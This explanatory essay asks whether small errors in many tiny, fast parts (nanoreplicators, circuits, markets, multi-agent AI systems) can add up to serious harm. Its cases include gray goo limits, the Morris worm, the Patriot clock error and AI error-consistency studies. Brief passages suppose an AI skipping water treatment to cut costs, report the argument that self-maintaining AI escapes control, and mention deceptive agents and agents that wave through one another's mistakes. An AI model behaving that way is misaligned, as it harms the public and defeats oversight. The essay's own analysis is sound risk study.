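# Whether small errors in many tiny, fast AI components can add up to serious harm

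## What is the disagreement about?

Nanotechnologists, engineers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether small errors in large numbers of tiny, fast parts can add up to serious harm. Many technologies are built from such parts, none of which works perfectly. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, trading programs send orders to stock exchanges around the clock, and companies have begun to run groups of AI programs that pass work to one another.

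Take a system of a trillion parts, each of which makes a billion operations a second, and suppose that a part gets one operation in a billion billion (10^18) wrong. That rate is an assumption for easy arithmetic, not a measurement. The expected number of errors per second is the number of parts, times the operations each makes per second, times the chance that an operation goes wrong:

10^12 × 10^9 × 10^-18 = 10^3

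So the system makes a thousand errors a second, or about 86 million a day, though any single part goes wrong only about once in 32 years. People who look at the total are therefore much more likely to worry than people who look at a single part.

The average also doesn't show when errors happen. An average of a thousand errors a second could come from a steady trickle scattered at random over the whole system, or from a system in which nothing goes wrong for 32 years and then all trillion parts fail at the same instant. Much of the dispute is about which case real systems resemble.

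### Terms and systems

A component is one of the many small parts of a system. A cycle is one round of its operation, such as a clock tick, a copy or a reply to a message. A local error is a departure from intended behaviour that begins in one component.

Local errors can be random, systematic or correlated. A clock makes random errors if it is as likely to gain a minute as to lose one each day, regardless of its earlier errors. Systematic errors go in the same direction every time, as when a clock gains a minute every day. Errors are correlated when they occur together in several components more often than chance would predict, usually because of a common cause, which is a single fault, input or dependency (such as a shared power supply) that makes many components fail at once.

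Engineers protect against such errors with redundancy, in which several components do the same job so that one failure does no harm, and error correction, which uses extra copies, checks or votes to find and repair errors. If these protections don't work, one failure may cause others, which cause more in turn, in a chain called a cascade. The spread ratio of a cascade is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

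The debate involves four kinds of system. One is circuits, where the components are transistors and memory cells, and a typical local error occurs when a cosmic ray turns a stored 0 into a 1.

Replicators are machines, programs or organisms that copy themselves. A copying error that later copies inherit is a mutation. Above a certain rate of copying errors, called the error threshold, a line of replicators loses its inherited information altogether. The number of replicators can grow, so any estimate of the combined effect of their errors has to account for that growth. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, calculated in 1986 that a replicator that copies itself every thousand seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, provided the raw materials lasted.

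Automated infrastructure and markets form a looser group that includes power grids, networks and exchanges where controllers and trading programs respond to one another faster than people can follow.

The newest kind is the multi-agent system, in which several AI agents exchange messages or act on the same environment. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company where one agent processes new employees, another sets up their computer access and a third arranges their pay. If the first agent records the wrong job title, the other two may act on it. Agents belong in this discussion because a company can run a great many of them and they work faster than the people who are supposed to supervise them, although they are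 large and slow compared with a transistor.

### The reassuring argument

The view that errors cannot make such systems dangerous has no standard statement. Its parts come from two debates. One was about nanotechnology, particularly microscopic machines that could copy themselves. The other is about AI, where several people have replied to claims that nobody could keep an advanced AI under control for long. Together, these parts form five premises.

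1. Tiny parts are weak. A single component has too little energy, material or information at its disposal to hurt anyone. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a version of this from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit group. A machine that could eat its way through the natural world would have to move about, shield itself, carry a complete set of blueprints, break down random chemicals and build new machines out of them, all in one small package. The fabricators in a nanofactory would only do the building, and would be inert once somebody unplugged them.

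2. Errors cancel. Some push a result up and others push it down, so the total stays small next to the number of operations. This premise comes from statistics more than from either debate.

3. Fast parts allow fast correction. A system that can do a billion things a second can also check a great many things a second. In the AI debate the point is usually about digital copying: a computer can compare a program with spare copies and repair any bit that differs. People already copy software in vast quantities every day, and it does not evolve.

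4. Faulty copies do not thrive. A random change to a working design nearly always makes the design worse, so the faulty copy breaks down or loses out to sound ones.

5. Failures stay local. Freitas and Merkle compare accidents with nanomachines to fires. A household extinguisher deals with a burning grease pan and sprinklers with a hotel room; beyond that there are fire engines, and for a forest there are bulldozers and air tankers. They expect an emergency service for nanotechnology to be just as effective, and call accident or malfunction the "least problematic danger" of a new technology.

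If all five premises hold, a system of tiny, fast components cannot do serious harm by error. The Center drew that conclusion about its own field, molecular manufacturing, in which nanomachines build products out of molecules. It said the field poses "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident". (Gray goo is the popular name for runaway replicators that turn the living world into copies of themselves.) But the Center thought that somebody might well build gray goo on purpose, for blackmail or as an irresponsible hobby.

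The conclusion can hold even if one premise is false, because an error has to get past several obstacles before it hurts anyone. Suppose that cancellation, correction, the failure of bad copies and local containment each stop 999 errors in every 1,000, and that they work independently. Of the thousand errors a second in the system above, one would then get through about every 32 years. With one obstacle removed, an error would get through about every 12 days, and with two removed, about every 17 minutes. These figures are invented, and real obstacles are less uniform. Many systems do not copy themselves, and cancellation shrinks a total instead of stopping particular errors. Still, the example shows how much the argument depends on the obstacles failing independently. They protect much less if one fault can disable several of them, as when a component and the program that checks it contain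 the same bug.

### The opposing argument

People who take the other side deny each premise.

People who think small errors can add up to serious harm reply that a weak component may control something powerful, and that a component that copies itself becomes many. Systematic or correlated errors add up instead of cancelling. Correcting errors takes time, and the checker can be wrong. Among many faulty copies, a few may copy themselves better than the original did, and those few will leave more descendants than the rest. A failing component can also overload or mislead its neighbours and start a cascade of failures.

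For the opponents to be right, enough of these denials must be true of the same system at the same time for a local error to lead to someone's injury. They do not all have to be true in every system. An error that nobody corrects does little harm if it does not spread beyond the component that made it.

The oldest source of this disagreement is the fear that self-reproducing machines, or replicators, will spread out of control. Freitas and Merkle trace that fear to writers of the 1910s. They also quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson called such machines, if used unwisely, "a rapid road to ecological disaster". The modern debate began with Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which he warned that "dangerous replicators could easily be too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". Drexler meant machines designed to survive in the open. In popular retellings,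 harmless machines gain that ability by accident, which is much more doubtful.

Drexler (2004) came to regret the effect of talk about goo, complaining in a newspaper article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that it had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues. He also pointed to a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix on how manufacturers could do without self-copying machines. This removes a reason to build replicators, but it does not settle what a faulty one would do if somebody built it anyway.

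The nanotechnologists' own safety rules, the Foresight Guidelines, treat the failure of faulty copies as something designers have to bring about, rather than something that happens naturally. Freitas and Merkle both helped draft this voluntary code, which the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing completed in 2000. The guidelines call for all replicated information to be free of errors, and they discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. They also call for designers to encrypt a replicator's blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint and leave the copy useless.

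Reliability engineering, the study of how and how often equipment fails, is a second source. Its practitioners contribute the vocabulary of common causes and cascades, and long experience of backups that failed along with the equipment they backed up. They do not generally argue that small errors end in catastrophe.

The most sweeping version concerns AI and comes from Forrest Landry, a software engineer, and Remmelt Ellen, who has spent several years explaining Landry's reasoning to AI safety researchers. They believe that a future AI that maintained and replaced all its own hardware without human help could not stay safe for humans. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (Remmelt, 2025, signed with Ellen's first name alone), Ellen argues that this is because selection acts through everything the components do in the physical world, while control acts only through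 computation. Ellen adds that error correction cannot close this gap.

Reid and colleagues, who wrote for the Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government, make a more modest claim about systems that organisations are already starting to use: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Several of the failures they describe contradict reassuring premises about small errors. Agents built on similar models can share a weakness and go wrong on the same input, so their errors do not cancel. Agents that are meant to check one another may instead accept one another's mistakes, leaving them uncorrected. One agent's unreliable work can also pass through the network and get worse on the way, so the failure does not stay local. These problems arise even under the fairly favourable conditions that Reid and colleagues assume throughout, in which a single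 organisation controls all the agents and nobody is attacking them.

### How much harm is serious?

The two sides often have different sizes of harm in mind. A costly accident destroys money, equipment or a service, but kills few people or nobody. An accident with many deaths kills dozens to many thousands of people in one region or industry, and the rest of the world can send help. A global catastrophe kills millions of people across several continents, or interrupts food, power or medicine so widely that no unaffected region is left to help. All three count as serious harm. The boundaries between them are a matter of convention, though the availability of outside help is a real difference.

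Evidence about harm of one size does not carry over to harm of another. A market crash that began with a faulty program would refute the claim that small errors always stay harmless, but would not show that they can kill millions. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology could be entirely right about accidental gray goo, and many expensive accidents could still happen. Drexler was writing about the largest harms in 1986, as Landry and Ellen are now. Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their analysis because, they say, it depends on what an organisation uses its agents for. This seems right, since the same misread message might cost a shop a refund but lead to a patient's death in a hospital.

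### Accumulated mistakes and wrong goals

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that competently pursues a goal its makers should not have given it, or did not know they had given it. That worry has little to do with small errors adding up across many components.

Two different failures could send untreated water to a city's homes. In the first, thousands of sensors each report the water as slightly cleaner than it is, and the controllers act on those readings. In the second, developers have trained an AI to keep costs down, and it skips treatment because treatment is expensive. More accurate sensors and more reliable controllers would prevent the first disaster, but in the second they would only help the AI skip treatment more consistently. The second case also involves a mistake, but it is one large mistake in setting the goal, whereas the first involves many small ones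 in carrying it out. A useful test is whether the harm would disappear if every component did its own job perfectly. If it would, the harm comes from accumulated mistakes.

Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction. They concentrate on unreliable agents and say little about deceptive ones because they judged that, as of July 2025, most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough. They warned readers to keep watching for deceptive agents as models improve. Deliberate misuse, such as the blackmailer with a vial of gray goo, also falls outside the question because the technology is doing what the blackmailer intends.

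Selection makes accumulated mistakes harder to distinguish from deliberate design. If some faulty copies spread better than others, then after enough generations the survivors may behave as though somebody had given them the goal of spreading. An observer who arrived late might be unable to tell them from copies that were designed to spread. Such a population still belongs with the accumulated mistakes, because it arose through small, unplanned changes.

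## Does being tiny make a component harmless?

Any single tiny component is weak. It holds little fuel, catches little sunlight and can move or build only a little at a time. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated the power and speed of imaginary nanorobots. (Ecophagy means eating the environment, and a biovorous machine feeds on living things.) A robot about a thousandth of a millimetre across might run on ten trillionths of a watt, so a trillion of them would draw ten watts, about as much as an LED bulb. Air is thick and sticky to something that small, so the robot could fly at about ten metres a second at best, roughly the speed of the wind.

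Output is just as limited. Chris Phoenix and Drexler considered a molecular fabricator, a machine that builds things a few atoms at a time. At a million cycles a second, they calculated, it would make about a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of product a year. This is easy to check. If each cycle adds one carbon atom, which weighs 2 × 10^-23 grams, then a year's output is

10^6 per second × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds × 2 × 10^-23 g ≈ 6 × 10^-10 g

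or a little over half a nanogram. By Phoenix's earlier calculation, a gram would take more than a billion years. A lone fabricator is therefore useless for making anything large, as Phoenix (2003) pointed out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, and the design in that paper combines a great many of them in one factory.

### Forty doublings

If each fabricator makes a nanogram a year, making a kilogram a year takes about a trillion of them. If one fabricator could copy itself, and its copies could do the same, there would be about 1.1 trillion (2^40) after 40 doublings. At the thousand seconds per copy that Drexler assumed in 1986, this would take about 11 hours.

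A nanogram is also heavy compared with the machine that makes it. Freitas estimated that a basic self-copying assembler would need at least 70 million atoms and weigh about 1.7 × 10^-15 grams. A nanogram is nearly 600,000 times as much, so a fabricator of that size could build its own weight in product about once a minute. A trillion such fabricators would weigh less than two milligrams.

Drexler had much faster production in mind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the technology, lists assembling one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) among the applications in his book *Nanosystems*. That would take about 3,000 trillion fabricators making a nanogram a year each, which is only 12 more doublings.

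A component's small size protects people only while the number of components is limited. Components that cannot copy themselves are safer in this respect, but manufacturers can still make them in very large numbers, as chipmakers do with transistors. If components can copy themselves, something else has to limit their numbers, such as a shortage of materials or energy.

### What would limit runaway copying?

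Freitas tried to work out how fast replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves. The calculation begins with no limits except the supply of carbon. If each machine takes a time τ to copy itself, and every finished part goes to work at once, the total mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines. With a copying time of 100 seconds, a single machine's descendants would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes per generation, and they can digest only certain foods.

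Several things would slow this down. Wind would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from one place. Freitas gives this limit little weight because somebody could release them at many sites, and using 10,000 sites would cut the month to six hours. An accident would presumably start in one place, though, so the limit would still apply. A shortage of sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because the nanorobot designs of the time contained far more of it than living things do.

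The tightest limit is heat. Building a kilogram of nanorobots would release about 100 megajoules, as much as burning five kilograms of wood. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it already has to radiate away what it receives from the sun. If the machines have consumed half of the living world and are about to double for the last time, the shortest time the last doubling can take is

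t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here E is the heat the doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature, P is the power of the sunlight the surface absorbs, and ε and σ are constants that determine how strongly a warm surface radiates. A shorter doubling time requires a hotter planet. In this simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth's average temperature starts at about 8°C.

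| Average surface temperature | Last doubling, at 100 MJ of heat per kg | Last doubling, at 0.1 MJ of heat per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | about 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that replicators which warmed the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world. That seems to be an underestimate, since it covers only the last doubling, and by the same reasoning the earlier heat-limited doublings would together take about as long again. Drexler had warned in 1986 that replicators might reduce the living world to dust "in a matter of days". If they released 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram they converted, replicators working that fast would boil the living world before they finished.

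The right-hand column is the weak point of this argument. Drexler thought that very efficient machines might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case heat would hardly slow them. Freitas replied that nobody had a design for such a machine, and that one able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient. His reply is plausible, but it rests on engineering judgement, since physics alone does not guarantee it.

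### Would anyone notice in time?

Heat would also reveal the replicators. In 2000, climatologists could immediately detect a warming of roughly 4°C, and faster replicators would produce more warming than that. Slower replicators could avoid thermal detection, but they would need many years, and Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year just to outpace plant regrowth. He recommended watching the Earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites, and concluded that vigilant monitoring would allow early detection in every scenario he examined.

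One of those scenarios, "gray dust", is less comforting. It would consist of airborne replicators that took their materials from the air and their energy from sunlight. They would be very difficult to build, but Freitas thought them possible in theory. If the population doubled every half hour or so, a single machine could grow into a worldwide layer thick enough to block the sun in two days. Existing instruments would detect the dust when it reached 1% of that amount, about three and a half hours before the layer was complete. The proposed defence is a fleet of nanorobots that would drag fine nets through the atmosphere, taking 24 hours for one sweep. The fleet would need a million launch sites, each with 88 kilograms of robots. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators at a hundred-millionth of the full amount, but that would still leave only about 14 hours.

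Being tiny makes gray dust more dangerous. A machine gathers carbon and sunlight through its surface but needs enough to build a copy of its full volume, so a machine half as wide copies itself in half the time. Ultraviolet light sets a lower limit on size, because very small machines have no room for a shield against it.

Freitas and Merkle expected defences against replicators to work, but accepted that developing and deploying them would take significant effort. None of these machines exists. Freitas thought that a replicator able to eat the living world was highly unlikely to arise purely by accident. Whether copying errors could produce one is a separate question. If one did exist, people would depend on the planet's heat budget and on defences prepared beforehand for protection, not on the replicator's small size.

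### Ten kilograms of virus

Viruses are tiny but become dangerous in large numbers. *The total number and mass of SARS-CoV-2 virions* (Sender, Bar-On and colleagues, 2021) estimated the combined weight of all the coronavirus particles in infected people at one time during the COVID-19 pandemic.

They started with rhesus macaques, the closest animals to humans for which researchers had measured the virus throughout the body. Two to four days after infection, each gram of the monkeys' lungs held between a million and 100 million copies of the virus's genetic material. Human lungs weigh about a kilogram. So if each copy belongs to one particle, a typical person at the peak of infection carries 10^9 to 10^11 particles. Some people carry far more, which raises the average to between 10^11 and 10^12. Sender and colleagues assumed that 1 to 10 million people were near their peak at any time, and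 that a particle weighs 10^-15 grams:

Low estimate: 10^11 × 10^6 × 10^-15 g = 100 g

High estimate: 10^12 × 10^7 × 10^-15 g = 10 kg

The range is wide, and even the low figure could be too high if much of the genetic material was loose rather than inside particles. Only about one in 10,000 particles infected cells in laboratory tests. If that ratio holds in the body, which is uncertain, the infectious particles weighed a gram at most. Sender and colleagues estimated that human bodies would produce between 1 and 100 tonnes of virus over the whole pandemic.

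According to the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026*, about 22.1 million more people died in 2020–2023 than expected from earlier trends. This includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care. Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 itself, and even this lower figure is large enough to count as a global catastrophe.

The pandemic shows that many things can be harmful together even if each one is tiny. But it is weak evidence about how often errors produce something so harmful, because the virus is not a faulty component, and natural selection had adapted its ancestors to spreading long before it infected people.

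### Harm through larger machines

A coronavirus particle cannot make anything by itself. The cell it infects builds 100,000 to a million new particles from the cell's own materials. Sender and colleagues estimated that only 10,000 to a million cells are infected at the peak of an infection, out of about 100 billion that might be infected. The virus also relies on its hosts to carry it from place to place, including by aeroplane.

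A tiny component can do harm through leverage, by controlling a larger machine or body. A transistor switches a minute current, but that current may be the signal that stops a pump. Leverage doesn't require large numbers of components, so limiting copying would not prevent it.

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats, is a popular but often overstated example of leverage. In laboratory experiments, infected rats and mice tend to show less fear of the smell of cats. It is less clear that the parasite steers them towards cats in particular, since some infected mice are bolder in general, perhaps because their brains are inflamed. Claims that the parasite makes people reckless rest mostly on correlations, which cannot show that it is the cause. *Toxoplasma* can cause severe illness in unborn children and in people with weak immune systems, but this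 does not require any control over behaviour.

The Morris worm is a better documented case. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines. It got in by exploiting flaws in common software, guessing passwords, and using settings that let one computer accept logins from another without a password.

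Morris did not want the worm to overload the computers, so it was supposed to check whether each one already had a copy. People could have kept it out by faking a positive result, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway after every seventh positive result. This was far too often, because copies checked the same computers again and again. The copies piled up and used so much processing time that the machines slowed down or stopped working.

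The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces this figure to an estimate that 10% of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected, a rate somebody applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. Most sites had removed the worm within two days, and it did no lasting damage.

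This accident was costly but did nothing worse. Experts told GAO, however, that a slightly different program could have erased files, or secretly altered them for weeks before anyone noticed. That program would not have needed to be much larger, because the infected computers could already change and delete their own files.

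## When do small errors cancel out, and when do they add up?

The number of errors a system makes does not determine how far wrong it goes. The argument that small errors won't add up to serious harm assumes that they mostly cancel, which is correct for one kind of error and badly wrong for others.

### A million steps

Imagine a counter that should stay at zero. At every step it makes an error of one unit, as likely up as down, whatever its earlier errors were. Call the errors e₁, e₂ and so on up to e_N, each of them either +1 or −1. Their sum is zero on average, but a particular sum can land some way from zero. To find out how far, square it:

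(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)² = (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) + (products such as 2e₁e₂)

Every square equals 1, so the first bracket equals N. Because the errors are independent, e₁e₂ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the second bracket averages zero. The squared total is therefore N on average, and the typical total is √N. After a million steps, the counter is typically off by about a thousand units.

If the errors are systematic, so that the counter gains one unit at every step, it is off by N units after N steps, or a million units after a million steps.

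Errors can also feed back, when each step starts from the result of the last one and enlarges the error in it. If each step enlarges the error by a fraction g, a starting error of one unit grows to (1 + g)^N after N steps. The last column of the table assumes that g is 0.1%.

| Steps | Random errors | Systematic errors | One error, fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
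| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10^434 |

After a thousand steps, the error that feeds back is still the smallest of the three, so a short test could easily miss it. No real quantity can reach 10^434 (the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms). Long before the error grew that large, the system would hit a physical limit or break, or somebody would switch it off.

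Feedback can also shrink errors. Suppose each step removes 0.1% of the accumulated error. Then even a systematic error of one unit per step never adds up to more than 1,000 units, because at that point each step removes as much as it adds.

Most real errors are partly random and partly systematic. If the random part of each error has size s and the systematic part has size b, then after N steps the random parts add up to about s√N and the systematic parts to about bN. These totals are equal when N = (s/b)². So if the systematic part is a thousandth the size of the random part, its total matches the random total after a million steps and is larger from then on. A component that makes a billion operations a second reaches that point in a millisecond. If the systematic part is only a millionth the size, it takes about 17 minutes. This is a reason not to rely on cancellation in fast systems,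 since a systematic error too small to notice in any one operation can soon outweigh all the random errors.

Errors also have to affect the same total to cancel out. If a hospital machine gives one patient a double dose and another patient nothing, the average dose is right, but both patients may come to harm.

### When every step has to work

Some tasks fail completely if a single step fails, which leaves nothing to cancel. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is

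(1 − p)^n

With one error per thousand steps on average, a task of 693 steps succeeds about half the time, and a task of a thousand steps succeeds about 37% of the time. A task of a million steps has less than one chance in 10^434 of succeeding. To succeed 37% of the time over a million steps, the system would need to average one error per million steps. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need to average about one per 100 million.

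The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that steps fail independently, and that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. Changing any of these can change the answer a great deal, even if the average stays at one error per thousand steps:

- If one particular step always fails and the other 999 never do, the task never succeeds.
- If errors come in bursts of ten, a thousand steps contain a tenth of a burst on average, and the task succeeds about 90% of the time.
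- If a check catches and repairs 99 errors out of every 100, the task succeeds 99% of the time.

The last assumption matters most for AI agents, which can often notice a mistake and go back. Using the formula to predict their performance on long tasks requires knowing how often they recover from mistakes, as well as how often they make them.

### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot missile battery meant to stop such attacks never engaged the Scud. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the reason was a small error in how the battery's computer converted time.

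The Army designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and to run for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries ran for days in one place, against missiles more than twice as fast as the targets they were designed for.

When the radar picked up something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed only what it saw inside the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the Scud was outside the gate, the system lost it.

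The battery's clock counted in tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But a tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest. This made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds, as the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* explains. By the time of the attack the battery had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

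3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

This systematic error grew in proportion to the running time. GAO calculated that the range gate was off by 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after eight hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. Beyond about 20 hours, the target was outside the gate. If the errors had been just as large but random, the clock would typically have been off by about 0.0002 seconds after 100 hours, and the gate would have moved by less than half a metre.

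*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Robert Skeel, 1992) explains how a partial repair to the Patriot's software stopped two systematic errors from cancelling. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If it gets both times wrong by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. But programmers had added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained.

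The Army had two weeks to prevent the failure. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials could have worked out with one multiplication that the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, at which point the system could no longer track a Scud. They didn't, because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Switching a battery off and on again would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

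The Dhahran failure is good evidence that a tiny systematic error can disable an important system. It is less clear that the error caused the 28 deaths. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the soldiers might have died even with an accurate clock.

### The shrinking stock index

In 1982 the Vancouver Stock Exchange introduced a share price index with a starting value of 1,000. Less than two years later the index had lost nearly half its value, although the average share had gained about 10% (Szpiro, 2006, *The Secret Life of Numbers*).

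A computer recalculated the index every time a share price changed, about 2,800 times a day, and kept three decimal places by dropping the remaining digits. In an example from the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in the National Law Review's *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?* (2018), the computer stored 540.32567 as 540.325, when the nearest value was 540.326. Each new value was calculated from the stored one, so the losses accumulated.

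In an unpublished note, *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985), the computer scientist Robert Floyd checked whether such small losses could explain the fall. He assumed that the computer cut the index from four decimal places to three. The dropped digit is then anything from 0 to 9, and the average loss is 0.00045 points. At 2,800 updates a day, this comes to about 1.3 points a day, or around 550 points over 22 months of trading. When consultants corrected the index, it was 574 points below its true value of 1,098.892.

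Ordinary rounding would have raised the index about as often as it lowered it. Over the same roughly 1.2 million updates, the total error would typically have been about a third of a point.

Vancouver's error was embarrassing but did little known damage, which seems to be normal for errors of this kind. In 1999 the mathematician G. W. Stewart asked colleagues in numerical analysis for stories of real trouble caused by rounding. He received 64 messages within two days, but they described surprisingly few separate incidents. *Embarrassments due to rounding error* (Stewart, 2001) lists four, including Dhahran and Vancouver. The other two did not involve accumulation. One was a rocket failure that began with a single number conversion, and the other was a German election in which a computer rounded the Greens' 4.97% of the vote up to the 5% they needed for seats. Stewart concluded that, apart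 from notable exceptions, "the problems due to roundoff are themselves at the level of roundoff". His colleagues could only report errors that somebody had noticed, but computers round numbers constantly, so specialists would presumably have had more to report if rounding often led to disaster.

### Making errors random on purpose

The record is good partly because engineers know the difference between errors that grow with √N and errors that grow with N, and can design for it. In stochastic rounding, a computer rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) uses π as an example. To three decimal places, ordinary rounding always turns 3.14159… into 3.142, too high by about 0.0004. Stochastic rounding gives 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 otherwise. If a computer adds up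 a million of these rounded values without further error, the total is about 407 too high with ordinary rounding, but typically within about half a unit of the right answer with stochastic rounding.

Stochastic rounding also keeps small additions from being lost. Suppose a computer stores only whole numbers and has to add 0.4 to 1,000 a million times. Ordinary rounding turns 1,000.4 back into 1,000 every time, so the total stays at 1,000 when it should reach 401,000. Stochastic rounding adds a whole unit about 40% of the time, so the total ends up close to 401,000.

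Developers now train large AI models with very short numbers, some only four bits long, to save time and memory. This produces a huge number of large rounding errors, and Nvidia, AMD, Graphcore and Google have all built stochastic rounding into AI chips. A single stochastic rounding is usually less accurate than an ordinary one, so developers use stochastic rounding for the parts of training where bias is most harmful, and ordinary rounding elsewhere.

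Even stochastic rounding is slightly biased in practice, because chips use random numbers of limited length. El Arar and colleagues suggest using about ten random bits for a sum of a million terms. This limits the bias to about a thousandth of a rounding step. After a million steps, a bias of that size would add up to about as much as the random errors.

Bias is especially harmful if the errors also cause further errors. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a long-standing problem in which training with flash attention, a popular fast method, would suddenly collapse. They found that biased rounding errors distorted the model's updates, which led to more errors, until the model's prediction error exploded. A small change that reduced the bias made training stable again. Such a collapse is hard to overlook, and the only thing lost is an expensive training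 run.

Robots may have a worse version of this problem. In imitation learning, a machine learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. A small mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some control problems, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps if the machine learns a simple, smooth way of acting. This can happen even when the expert and the physical system are both stable. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth. With discrete choices, such as the words a language model picks, the error grows at most polynomially (for example, with the square or cube of the number of steps). The proof concerns the hardest problems of each type, so it does not imply that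 most robots will behave this way.

### Are AI models' errors random or systematic?

Statisticians call the systematic part of an error bias and the scattered part variance. Suppose that a 70-kilogram person steps on a bathroom scale twice and it shows 72 and then 74. The average reading is 73, so the bias is 3. Each reading is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, which is the bias squared plus the variance:

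10 = 3² + 1

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to language models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and calculated the share of its error that came from variance, which they call error-incoherence. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety (such as how the model would respond to being disconnected), and 500 programming problems, where each failed automatic test counted as an error. If a model's code passes a test in 27 of 30 runs, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 90%. If the code fails every time, the incoherence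 is zero.

In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably less consistent.

Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were mostly as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

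When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as the square-root law predicts, and the bias did not change. Averaging helps with exam questions, but it cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

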